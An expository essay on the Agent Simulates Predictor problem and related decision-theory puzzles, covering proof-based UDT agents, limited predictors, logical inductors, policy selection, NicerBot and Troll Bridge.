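Slepnev's formal version of ASP uses a simpler agent, which generates every proof up to some large maximum length and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor generates proofs only up to a much smaller maximum length, but it has the extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent.

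1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will prove that the opaque box holds some amount X. The predictor knows this without knowing X.
2. The agent will therefore prove that one-boxing yields X and that two-boxing yields X plus $1,000.
3. Suppose the agent one-boxes anyway. It takes the act with the best proven payoff, so it must also have proved that one-boxing yields more than X plus $1,000.
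4. If it really one-boxes, its two proofs about one-boxing contradict each other. But the predictor's extra axiom rules out a contradiction in the agent's proof system.
5. So the agent will two-box, and the predictor leaves the box empty.

The predictor never needs to look at the agent's long calculation. It needs only the rule by which the agent uses the result.

### The same problem with the advantages swapped

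The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire later worked out two set-ups that differ in who has the stronger axioms and who has the longer search. In both, the predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. It fills the box if it finds a proof of one-boxing and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent looks for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first act for which it finds one. If it finds no proof, it two-boxes.

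| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's axioms and search | ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | Peano arithmetic, proofs of any length |
| Predictor's axioms and search | Peano arithmetic, proofs of any length | ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length |
| Agent's choice | One-boxes | Two-boxes |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Both results rest on a lemma about programs that give one of two answers. Suppose ZFC has a short proof that such a program finishes within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that the program answers "one-box" if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does.

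ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, so it proves that if Peano arithmetic proves the program returns a given answer, the program does return it. The converse holds because the program finishes, and a step-by-step record of its run is a proof of the answer in Peano arithmetic. This record may be enormous, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists, which takes a proof about as long as the written form of N.

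Take the trusting agent first. Its search has a fixed limit, so the lemma applies to the agent's own program.

1. ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does. The predictor searches all the proofs of Peano arithmetic, so the box is full if and only if the agent one-boxes.
2. It follows in ZFC that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000.
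3. The agent begins by looking for an act that yields $1,001,000. If it found a proof for either act, it would take that act, and by step 2 the payoff would be a different sum. ZFC would then contain a contradiction. So if ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no such proof.
4. It moves on to $1,000,000. The same argument rules out a proof for two-boxing, but step 2 provides one for one-boxing, and the agent takes only the opaque box.
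5. The agent's whole search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can retrace it and prove that the agent one-boxes. The predictor finds this proof and fills the box.

The agent only needs to prove that the prediction will be correct, which is much easier than working out what the prediction is. Given this proof, the contents of the box still depend on the agent's choice.

With the systems swapped, the fixed limit is on the predictor's search, and the lemma applies to the predictor.

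1. Peano arithmetic can retrace the predictor's search, so the agent will prove that the box is full if it is full, and that it is empty if it is empty.
2. Suppose the box is full. The agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, the highest sum on its list, and takes both boxes.
3. Suppose the box is empty. The agent finds no proof that any act yields $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. It then proves that two-boxing yields $1,000, and takes both boxes.
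4. ZFC can go through steps 1 to 3 in a short proof. The predictor therefore proves that the agent two-boxes, and leaves the box empty.

Steps 2 and 3 assume that Peano arithmetic proves no falsehoods, since otherwise the agent might also find a proof in favour of one-boxing. The predictor can prove this assumption in ZFC, whose stronger axioms let it finish the argument.

The simulating agent proves that the box is empty, and therefore that one-boxing yields $0. To prove that the box is full if it one-boxes, the agent would have to show that the predictor's proofs about it are correct. It cannot do this in Peano arithmetic, which cannot prove even that ZFC is consistent, let alone that what ZFC proves about the agent is true.

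In LaVictoire's model, one party runs a search of limited length and the other has an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell at once whether an endless search would ever succeed. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gives both parties oracles. The party with weaker axioms uses Peano arithmetic plus every true statement that all whole numbers have some mechanically checkable property, such as "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic." Both models give the same result, so it does not depend on the choice of length limit.

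Because LaVictoire swaps both the axioms and the searches, comparing the two cases cannot show how much each contributes. Slepnev's version helps a little in separating their effects. As one commenter on *Example decision theory problem* noted, a predictor without the extra axiom finds no proof of the agent's choice. Under LaVictoire's rules, it would leave the box empty for every agent whose choice it could not prove. A predictor with a shorter search needs some other advantage to predict at all, and better axioms are not always enough. LaVictoire had conjectured that they would be in a broad class of simple problems, but *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* disproves this with cases in which a predictor with all the axioms of Peano arithmetic and further correct ones still cannot predict a proof-based agent.

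### Trusting the predictor's axioms

One defence of the simulating agent is that it is right to two-box, because it reasons in Peano arithmetic and has no grounds there for thinking that ZFC is sound, and so none for thinking that the prediction matches its choice. People who meet a stranger claiming to predict them would reasonably take both boxes too. The agent's proofs are still odd, because it proves that one-boxing would bring $0, when an agent with no view about the predictor's reliability might be expected to prove nothing about what one-boxing would bring.

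In these models, the agent's system or the predictor's can have an axiom stating that the other is consistent, but not both. The predictor's system already has one, so the natural remedy of giving the agent one too fails. A commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out that both systems would then be inconsistent. Suppose the agent's system contained a contradiction. The predictor's system could verify this, which would contradict its axiom, so it would be inconsistent too. The agent can follow this argument, and its new axiom says that the predictor's system is consistent, so it can prove that its own system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

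Trust alone would also not help an agent that has already run the predictor. If it finds that the box is empty and is sure that the predictor is right, it learns that it will two-box, which gives it no reason to one-box. Drescher's informal statement of the problem does not mention axioms, and the agent in it can be completely confident in the predictor and still lose the million. The defence explains why the simulating agent in LaVictoire's model cannot copy the trusting agent's proof, but it does not resolve ASP.

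One could replace the missing axiom with a probability that the predictor's system is consistent, as a reasoner under logical uncertainty would. But an agent that expects a sound predictor to predict it correctly may treat its own two-boxing as evidence that the predictor is unsound, and so value two-boxing as if the box might then be full.

### Whether the problem is fair

No agent can do well in every possible problem. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine a rule of always picking the act that comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward only the agents that follow this rule and punish all others, but that would not make the rule rational. They call such a problem unfair because the payoff depends on how the agent decides. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, so any agent that predictably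 takes one box gets the million.

In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Chris Leong argues that ASP fails this test. The predictor can foresee an agent's choice only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, so two agents that would both take one box may receive different sums. Slepnev agreed that ASP does not seem fair in spirit. Slepnev had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT: one of single-player games, one of programs with a halting oracle, and one of formulas in provability logic. ASP fits none of them, and Slepnev had not managed to define a fair class for ordinary programs.

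Leong is right that the algorithm matters, but it matters much less than in the alphabet case. The alphabet predictor would not reward an agent that made the same choices for other reasons. The predictor in ASP pays any agent it can establish will one-box, however that agent reaches its decision. The agent only has to be predictable with limited means, and every imperfect predictor requires something similar. The predictor in Yudkowsky and Soares's own statement of Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. If some of its errors involve one-boxers that are hard to predict, that problem also treats agents differently according to how they compute.

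In another reply to Leong, the agent and predictor face a long series of ASP problems. More computing power is available in each problem than in the last, so both sides know how all the earlier ones went. A predictor that learns from this record will come to expect whatever the agent regularly does, and the agent's source code no longer matters. This makes the problem fair, but it relies on a record that parties to a single exchange don't have.

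A further exchange was about the purpose of calling ASP unfair. If some decision theory could handle ASP without doing worse on other problems, excluding it as unfair would only be an excuse for not solving it. Leong suspected that doing well on ASP means doing badly on other problems. The reply was that an agent could first work out what kind of problem it faced and then apply whichever theory suits it, and that this procedure would itself be a decision theory that does well on both kinds. In ASP this works if the predictor can foresee both how the agent classifies the problem and what it then chooses. A short rule such as "one-box if the predictor is weaker than you" would meet this condition, but it would be a patch that doesn't explain why an agent that knows the contents of the box should follow it.

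Some critics go further and deny that ASP is a proper decision problem. One commenter on Slepnev's post argued that the world in a decision problem may depend on an agent's strategy, meaning its rule for turning observations into acts, but not on the decision theory that produced the strategy. On this view, ASP is ill-posed because its predictor reasons about UDT itself. But the predictor reasons about UDT only to find out what the agent will do, just as someone might read a chess program's code to predict its next move.

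According to another objection, the predictor is equivalent to a rock with "two-boxing" written on it, since its output does not depend on the agent's decision. An agent facing a rock should take both boxes and has nothing to regret. Drescher accepted that there is no dependence in the sense UDT uses, but replied that the problem calls into question whether this is the right sense. UDT's own verdict cannot settle that question. The comparison also fails because the predictor, unlike the rock, would change its prediction if the agent were replaced with a simple program that always one-boxes.

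### Whether a different algorithm would be better

Drescher objected that a UDT agent would do better running a different decision theory, one that the predictor can tell will not two-box here. Causal decision theorists can answer, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that the set-up rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this answer works only against a theory already known to be bad. Choosing the alphabetically first option, for example, fails in most other problems, so its success in one problem built for it does not show that it is a good rule. Using the same answer against one-boxing in general assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. Even causal decision theorists can favour becoming a one-boxer before the prediction, and an agent in ASP that could rewrite itself in time would do so.

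That shows what an agent should want to be beforehand, but it does not yet give the agent a reason to turn down $1,000 once it knows the box is empty. Drescher himself made this point about the advice to cultivate a disposition to one-box. Unless the disposition removes the later choice, the agent still needs a reason to act on it when the time comes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks there is no such reason, and calls Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, a close relative of UDT, "insane" in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent that has simulated its predictor is in much the same position as one that can see into the boxes.

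*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) traces such disagreements to what each side judges. Critics judge the act in the situation that has arisen, while defenders judge the policy across all the situations that could have arisen, and the word "rational" does not settle which is correct. In a trade, the weaker party needs to know what the stronger party will do, and whether that counts as rational matters less. If the stronger party judges each act by what it has already computed, the box stays empty either way.

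Extra computing power can sometimes help an agent against a predictor. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* also considers a predictor that simulates an agent capable enough to tell whether it is in the simulation. That agent can one-box when simulated and two-box in reality, and collect $1,001,000. The predictor in ASP does not simulate the agent, so the agent cannot use this strategy.

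The obvious improvement is for the agent not to run the predictor, or to decide before the predictor finishes. Slepnev's formal agent cannot do this, because its code makes it generate every proof up to the limit and use them all. One reader asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any very long proof leads to only $1,000. The existing agents could find such a proof but could not act on it. The agent loses the million only because it uses the simulation's result in its decision, so an agent that ran the simulation and ignored the result could still one-box. The predictor would have to confirm that the agent works this way, with far less computing power than the agent has.

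## A predictor that can run the agent only for a limited time

In the limited predictor problem, which Slepnev published in 2012, the predictor runs the agent's program for up to N steps, unlike the predictor in ASP, which never runs it. If the program returns a choice within N steps, the predictor predicts that choice. Otherwise, it assumes that the agent will two-box and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent has the source code of the whole set-up, including the value of N.

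| | Agent finishes within N steps | Agent takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that is still thinking after step N should take both boxes, because the opaque box is certainly empty. The agent is the stronger party and can run for more than N steps, but it ends up with $999,000 less if it does.

Wei Dai described nearly the same case in an April 2010 mailing-list message, later republished in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. Dai's predictor simulates the agent for 10^100 steps, while the agent can run for 10^200 steps without penalty. Dai wrote that a UDT agent seemed to spend too long thinking in both this case and Drescher's problem, but that the similarity might be superficial.

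A program that only one-boxes would collect the million immediately. Slepnev wanted an agent that works out the answer from the source code, so that it would still succeed if someone swapped the labels of the two acts or added comments to the code. Such an agent needs time to read the problem, so Slepnev considered only values of N above some minimum.

### Handing the work to an oracle

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes a proof-based agent that can find out in one step whether a statement has a proof, however long the proof is. Like the agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits*, it guards against misleading proofs by taking any act that it can prove it will not take. With the oracle, this safeguard covers proofs of every length.

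This agent solves the limited predictor problem when N exceeds the agent's running time. The oracle answers instantly, so the agent's program takes few steps, and the number of steps can be proved. The predictor can also use the oracle when it runs the agent's program. It can therefore be proved from the axioms that the prediction will be correct, so the agent one-boxes.

The oracle removes much of the inequality between the parties, since the predictor gets the result of the same unlimited search in a single step. Still, the result shows that the agent loses the million here because its way of choosing takes too long for the predictor to run without an oracle, and not because of the way of choosing itself.

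### Why an ordinary search misses the deadline

An agent without an oracle has to look for proofs itself. Slepnev found that if it goes through every possible text in order of length, it fails for most values of N. The argument concerns algorithmically random numbers, which have no description much shorter than their own digits.

1. The predictor's source code has to contain N. If N is algorithmically random, this takes about log N binary digits (with the logarithm in base 2).
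2. A proof about the payoff has to quote the program that computes it, which includes the predictor. The proof is therefore longer than log N digits.
3. The number of possible texts doubles with each extra digit, so there are about N texts of log N digits.
4. The agent has to go through all of these before it reaches the proof. By then it has used more than N steps, and the predictor has stopped.

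For example, a random N of about 10^30 has 100 binary digits, and there are about 1.3 × 10^30 texts of that length. A larger N doesn't help, because each extra digit doubles the length of the search as well as the predictor's time. Numbers with short descriptions are also rare. Fewer than one in a thousand of the numbers below 2^100 has a description of under 90 binary digits.

The argument depends on the agent searching for proofs without using the source code as a guide. The source code already contains N, yet the agent spends nearly all its time on candidate proofs that get N's digits wrong. An agent that could copy the program into a proof wherever needed would avoid most of this waste. Slepnev kept the exhaustive search and looked for values of N that would allow it to finish.

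### An agent that reasons about its own running time

The search can succeed if N is enormous but has a short definition. For instance, 10^(10^(10^4)) takes only a few characters to define, although nobody could write out its digits.

Slepnev adapted the agent from *A model of UDT without proof limits*. After finding proofs about payoffs, that agent runs a second search, for proofs that it will not take some act. This search covers all proofs of length up to 10^L, where L is the length of the longest payoff proof the agent has found. The agent's total running time therefore has an upper limit, which Slepnev called g(L). The new agent looks for proofs of statements with two conditions, such as "if I one-box and finish within g(L) steps, I get $1,000,000".

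That statement is easy to prove when g(L) is less than N, because the predictor can then run the agent until it finishes. The agent one-boxes within g(L) steps, which makes both conditions true.

The statement mentions running time because an agent trying to prove only that one-boxing yields the million would have to show that it will finish in time, which depends on when its own search succeeds. One reader asked whether the mention was necessary, since a proof of the simpler statement would cover running time implicitly, but neither the reader nor Slepnev could see a short proof that the agent will finish in time.

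The agent solves every case in which N is greater than g(L), but g(L) is huge because going through all texts up to length 10^L takes roughly 10^(10^L) steps. If the proof has 5,000 symbols, an N of 10^(10^(10^4)) is large enough. An N written out in ordinary digits is never large enough, because the proof must have at least as many symbols as N has digits.

The second search takes up much of this computation. It has to be long enough to combine a misleading proof about an act's payoff with the correct one, because together they prove that the agent will not take that act. A reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* suggested that a length of L + 1 would be enough, instead of 10^L. Slepnev agreed that this should work in practice, and said the longer search was mostly for reassurance and to make the agent's behaviour easier to prove. With the shorter search, an N of 10^100,000 would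 probably be enough for a proof of 5,000 symbols, though N would still need a short definition.

### Controlling facts other than one's choice

UDT was designed for problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent chooses. Slepnev's agent treats its running time as a choice too, like one-boxing. A program can contain a full description of itself, so the agent can calculate how long it will run under each plan and choose one that finishes within N steps.

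The same method could extend to memory use and other properties of a program. Slepnev suggested that a cleverly written program could sometimes decide to waste time, or to run for an even number of steps. The limited predictor problem requires less control than this, because returning the same choice earlier never does any harm. An agent that does not know N therefore has no better strategy than to choose one-boxing as soon as it has an adequate reason.

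In other problems, finishing early hurts the agent. Dai's 2010 message also describes a predictor that uses 10^100 steps, and any shortcuts it can find, to predict which of a million boxes the agent will choose. The predictor puts $1 million in every box except that one. The agent has 10^100 + 10^50 steps but no copy of the predictor's source code. An agent that chooses early is easy to simulate and gets nothing, so this agent needs a way of choosing that the predictor cannot reproduce.

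Dai tried to handle all such cases with UDT2, a theory in which the agent chooses both a program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. The main example is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which one party has 10^100 computing steps and the other has far more. If each chooses its move directly, the stronger party is likely to compute the weaker party's move and then defect.

Under UDT2, the weaker party might instead turn itself into a program K, which simulates the original versions of both parties. K cooperates if both turned into K within a certain time, and otherwise defects. The stronger party may foresee that the weaker one will become K, but K's move still depends on what the stronger party does. With the payoffs from the earlier one-shot exchange, the stronger party gets 3 if it also becomes K in time and at most 1 if it does not. Foreseeing the weaker party's choice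 therefore no longer gives the stronger party a reason to defect.

The time limit has to be short enough for the weaker party to run K's simulations. Both parties have to arrive at the same K and the same limit, which makes the arrangement fragile in the same way as programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Dai was not very happy with UDT2 and had no precise formulation of it. One idea was to interrupt the agent's reasoning at intervals and ask whether turning into some program now would be better than thinking further. A later, more exact proposal is to choose a policy from an early stage of a logical inductor.

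### Deciding early enough for the predictor to follow

An agent that controls its running time might also do better in ASP itself. The predictor cannot follow a long simulation, but it might be able to follow a short argument for one-boxing. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) proposed a way for the agent to reach such an argument before it learns the prediction.

In Nesov's version, the predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and predicts two-boxing if it finds none. The agent searches for M steps and takes both boxes if it discovers in that time that the predictor will predict one-boxing. Such a discovery would make a proven prediction false, so if the axioms are sound, the agent cannot learn within M steps that the box is full. It may still be able to prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor will have predicted this. One-boxing then looks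 better, as it does in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply predict two-boxing, given that rule. Dai objected that an agent searching all proofs up to a sufficient length must eventually find one that retraces the predictor's whole run. Nesov replied that the agent would stop long before that, because M is very small compared with what the agent could do. It would decide as soon as it had proved the conditional statement, and stopping that early might also make it simple enough for the predictor to follow.

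Such an early stop should easily be possible. In the discussion of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a commenter pointed out that the obvious way to prove what a program does is to write out the machine's memory after every step. This can take about n² symbols for n steps, or a trillion symbols for a million steps. A general argument that the predictor will be right could be far shorter. But Nesov did not prove that the agent would find this argument in time, or that the predictor could then follow it. He listed a formal proof as an open problem.

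The proposal does not require the agent to know exactly how long the predictor runs, but someone has to set M well below the time needed to simulate the predictor. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov answered that the post did not offer a complete decision procedure, and that an agent should perhaps try to keep many kinds of facts unpredictable, as long as it could still predict them given an assumption about its own choice.

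*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* proposes an agent that needs no fixed M. One part of the agent runs other programs for a limited time, another looks for proofs that two programs return the same result, and a third divides the available time between them. The agent starts with small limits and raises them only until it can rank its options. The proposal assumes the predictor has nearly the same source code as the agent but less computing power. The agent should therefore prove early on that the prediction will match its choice, and one-box. It doesn't need to know the predictor's limit, but such a proof is much easier to find for a near-copy than for an unfamiliar program.

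An agent might also learn when to stop deliberating. In an online exchange about ASP, one participant suggested that the agent spend the first part of its time on smaller problems of the same kind, where it could discover that deciding early leads to better outcomes. If it learned this too late, it would probably still have to two-box. Another participant considered repeated encounters, in which the agent could learn that the predictor cooperates whenever the agent cooperates without running programs that need a lot of computation. This method depends on having a series of encounters, but the agent doesn't need to know the predictor's limit.

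### Trusting a prediction before computing it

An agent that decides early has to rely on the prediction being right. Alex Mennen proposed an agent that uses probabilities for mathematical statements instead of the proofs that earlier agents use. It compares the expected payoffs given each act, and it has to decide soon enough for the predictor to simulate the decision. It also has to think that the predictor's axioms, which may be stronger than its own, are probably consistent.

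A commenter asked for a proof that this agent would one-box, and Mennen had none. Suppose the predictor's method would fill the box if its axioms were inconsistent. The agent might assign a probability of one in a million to the predictor being inconsistent and the agent two-boxing, and one in ten billion to the predictor being consistent and the agent two-boxing by mistake. Conditional on two-boxing, the probability that the predictor is inconsistent is then about 99.99%, and the expected payoff is about $1,000,900, slightly more than one-boxing can yield. So the agent two-boxes, even though it began almost certain that the predictor was consistent.

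Mennen conceded that this was more serious than it had first seemed. The agent appears to behave well only if it doesn't trust itself too much, which would be disastrous when it makes a series of decisions and has to rely on its own later choices. Mennen wanted to replace the agent's expected payoff given that it two-boxes with the payoff it would get if it were to two-box, but did not know how to define the latter.

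An agent can decide early and still simulate the predictor later. Mennen suggested that if the problem also required the agent to report a correct simulation, the agent could divide its output into parts, choosing the boxes early and leaving the simulation to a separate subroutine. It would need a way to find this division before the predictor ran out of time.

In *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, LaVictoire's model replaces the agent's confidence in the predictor with proof. The agent uses an ordinary oracle, and it one-boxes only when the predictor has a second-level oracle, which can answer questions about programs that use ordinary ones. The model therefore does not help a stronger party that wants to be predictable. It also does not represent running time, and the agent's decision rule gives it no way to leave its oracle unused.

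## An agent that picks its policy before it has thought for long

A logical inductor's beliefs change with every step it runs, so running time is part of the model. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes an inductor as a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. When the inductor gives a statement a probability of 50%, anyone may buy or sell shares in it for 50 cents.

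The traders are programs, and a market is a logical inductor if, very roughly, no program that runs reasonably fast and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits. If the prices never came to reflect a simple pattern, some program could make unlimited profits by betting on it, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this often happens long before the inductor has time to check the statements one by one. An inductor can therefore come to assign a high probability to an agent one-boxing at the end of a very long calculation, because the agent did so at the end of many shorter ones.

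The decision theorist Abram Demski put ASP into this setting in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent faces one problem from an infinite series. In problem *n*, the agent can run the inductor for *n* steps and the predictor can run it for fewer, so the agent has time to retrace everything the predictor does. In one version, the predictor fills the opaque box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. The proof-based versions of ASP also gave the predictor stronger axioms. That advantage disappears here because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust what stronger axioms prove.

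### Why the latest beliefs favour two-boxing

Suppose the agent runs the inductor for all *n* steps and takes the act with the highest expected payoff. By then the inductor has determined whether the box is full, so the agent expects $1,000 more from two-boxing, as the UDT agent did in the original problem.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) explains why the inductor's experience with earlier problems in the series doesn't correct this. An agent's beliefs about an act it never takes can stay wrong forever. For example, an agent that can take either $5 or $10 may keep taking the $5 because a rich trader bets that taking the $10 would turn out worse. The bet is void whenever the agent takes the $5, so the trader never loses money. The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent acts at random in a small share of problems, at moments the inductor cannot predict.

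In Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns through random exploration learns to two-box, even though predictable one-boxing earns more. Suppose the agent one-boxes in 99 problems out of 100 and two-boxes in the other, which is chosen at random. The predictor cannot foresee the exceptions, so it fills the opaque box every time. The agent gets $1,000,000 when it one-boxes and $1,001,000 when it two-boxes, so it learns to two-box. Once it mostly two-boxes, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 for two-boxing and nothing when it occasionally tries one-boxing. Exploration misleads the agent because it shows only the results of unexpected actions, while the predictor fills the box only when it expects one-boxing.

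### Policy selection

In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski looked for a form of exploration that other parties could predict. An inductor stopped at an early step cannot predict its own exploration, but a predictor that runs longer can. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* builds an algorithm on this difference, using a slowly growing function *f* so that *f*(*n*) is much smaller than *n*.

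1. Run the inductor for *f*(*n*) steps.
2. Use its beliefs at that point to estimate the payoff from adopting each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that receives the inductor's later beliefs and returns an act.
3. Adopt the policy with the highest estimate, except in a few problems where the agent tries another policy at random.
4. Run the inductor up to step *n*, pass its beliefs to the chosen policy, and perform the act that the policy returns.

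The list of policies grows slowly with *n*. If it grew too fast, the agent would keep choosing policies whose payoffs it had overestimated.

One policy on the list is "take the act that the later beliefs rank highest", which makes the agent two-box as before. Another is "one-box whatever the later beliefs are". In ASP the predictor runs for longer than *f*(*n*) steps, so it can retrace the first three steps of the algorithm and see which policy the agent adopts. When the agent tries the one-boxing policy, the predictor foresees this and fills the box. The early inductor learns from those cases that the policy is correlated with getting $1,000,000. It hasn't yet computed the prediction for problem *n*, which would remove that correlation, so the agent adopts the one-boxing policy. At step *n* the agent knows that the box is full and still takes only that box.

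With a 95% cutoff, an agent can expect slightly more than the $1,000,000 it would get by always one-boxing. Its policy can leave the act to a pseudorandom process that the predictor cannot foresee, so that the predictor learns only the odds. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p* and *p* is above the cutoff, the box is full and the expected payoff is $1,000,000 plus (1 − *p*) × $1,000, or about $1,000,050 when *p* is just above 95%. At 94% the box is empty and the agent averages $60. An early inductor with imprecise beliefs should probably not try for the extra $50, because the gamble loses money on average if the chance of falling below the cutoff is more than 1 in 20,000. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to its confidence, each percentage point of two-boxing loses $10,000 and gains $10, so the agent one-boxes every time.

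A short run of an inductor works better than a short search for proofs. Nesov had proposed that a proof-based agent stop searching before it could learn the prediction. In a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, Demski agrees that an agent that always stopped early could one-box, but sees no way for it to stop early in ASP and think longer elsewhere. To do that, it would have to prove both that it was still early enough for the predictor to follow its choice and that the predictor's conclusions were sound. Demski thinks it very unlikely that any length of proof search allows both, because of the limited-length version of Löb's theorem. An inductor can assign a high probability to the predictor's soundness without proving it, so there is probably a stretch of its run in which both conditions hold.

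Once the agent has picked its policy, it no longer has a choice, so it doesn't need a reason to leave the $1,000 behind. Policy selection therefore gets the agent the million without settling whether one-boxing is still rational at that later stage.

### How long is long enough

The method works only if the inductor's beliefs become sensible before it computes the fact that it should not yet know. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Its guarantees concern the long run, and the more slowly *f* grows, the larger *n* must be to get there. Suppose beliefs become sensible after 100 steps. If *f*(*n*) is the logarithm of *n* in base 2, the agent chooses sensibly only when *n* is at least 2^100, or about 10^30. If *f*(*n*) is the square root of *n*, an *n* of 10,000 is enough.

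With the faster-growing function, the first stage may run longer than the predictor can at larger values of *n*. If *n* is one million, the square root gives the first stage 1,000 steps, and a predictor that runs for only 500 cannot follow it. The logarithm would give it 20 steps, when the agent's beliefs are still unreliable. If the predictor runs for only 50 steps, no choice of *f* helps, because the agent cannot choose a sensible policy in so few steps. So the agent's advantage in computing power matters less than whether the weaker party can follow a first stage long enough to choose a good policy.

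*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* includes a case that looks more like a trade. A creator wants flowers planted, examines an agent's code, and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it would prefer planting them to never existing. This is ASP with existence as the reward instead of the million dollars. An agent that selects its policy before it can tell whether it exists will plant the flowers. But it would be natural to give an agent axioms about itself, or sensory data, from the start. It could then infer that it exists before selecting a policy, and the argument for planting would fail.

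Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" and says it offers no principled way to choose *f*. Richard Ngo later asked why not add more stages, so that a very early inductor chooses how a slightly later one will choose the policy. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on the subject, replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but also give more control to a stage with very little information. Soto thinks the problem is unsolvable in general, because one would already need to know which information to ignore. Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent look for problems like ASP at the very beginning and decide at once how to handle them. Demski answered that the agent's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognise such problems.

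Demski writes in reply to Ngo that, in acausal trade, an agent that ignores too much of what it has learned may give up control to entities that people do not think exist, because its early beliefs took them seriously. If it ignores too little, it may miss out on cooperation with distant parties. Demski would prefer to follow human intuitions about which facts to ignore, but no one has turned those intuitions into a rule.

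### NicerBot and other players

Demski is much less sure what policy selection would do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the other player, unlike the predictor in ASP, has aims of its own. One plausible result is a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one it assigns to the other player cooperating.

In the one-shot exchange where cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1, suppose NicerBot cooperates with a probability one percentage point higher than its opponent's. For each extra point of cooperation, the opponent gives up 0.01 and gains 0.03, until NicerBot reaches 100%. The opponent therefore does best by cooperating 99% of the time, which earns it 3.01 and leaves NicerBot with 2.97. If two NicerBots simply matched each other's probability, any shared level would be consistent, including zero. Because each instead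 tries to be slightly more cooperative than the other, the only consistent outcome is for both to cooperate fully.

The 99% response shows that two NicerBots are not quite in equilibrium, though Demski thinks play might stay close to that point. *Predictable Exploration* describes two larger weaknesses. Agents that act on their latest beliefs will defect against NicerBot, which then almost always defects too. A shrewd opponent might also defect against NicerBot to teach the agent that only a much more generous policy earns cooperation. This is again the problem of dividing the gain, since a player that can shape what another learns can hold out for a larger share.

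Demski expected the outcome to change dramatically if the two players used different functions *f*, but did not work out how. A player with a smaller *f* chooses its policy at an earlier step, so the other player may be able to see that policy and adjust. Computing power alone does not determine who goes first, because a player that can think for a very long time may still choose its policy after only a few steps.

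By 2019 Demski had become more doubtful about early commitment in games between several agents. In the discussion of *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), Demski accepted that early commitments generally work but made an exception for cooperation between agents that reason alike. The reason was commitment races, in which each party gains by binding itself first. Policy selection does well against a predictor because the predictor looks at the policy after the agent has chosen it. If both parties select policies early, neither can look at the other's before choosing, and each has to guess with immature beliefs.

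Copies of one program avoid part of this difficulty, because they start with the same beliefs and so make the same guess. Strangers' inductors may begin with quite different prices, and nothing makes those prices agree before experience has corrected them. If strangers think for longer to understand each other, they also come closer to computing each other's choices. They could instead learn by imagining many rounds of the same game, but repeated games usually have many stable outcomes, including mutual defection, and policy selection cannot steer both parties towards a better one.

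### The troll under the bridge

Policy selection also fails in Troll Bridge, a problem with no trading partner. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses because of its exploration rule. The agent is safe if it crosses because it thinks crossing is best. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* nevertheless sketches a proof that the agent will learn not to cross, an idea that Demski credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat.

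1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. Suppose the agent crosses all the same. If its early inductor has run for long enough, it gives the proven statement a probability close to 1, so it would not have selected a policy of crossing. The agent must have crossed through exploration.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one.
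4. The agent can follow these steps. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove outright that crossing leads to an explosion.
5. From then on the agent crosses only when it explores, and each time the bridge blows up.

The same reasoning makes two FairBots cooperate, but here the self-fulfilling proof leads to a bad outcome. A slower *f* only delays the result, because as long as *f* keeps growing, the first stage eventually runs long enough to find the proof.

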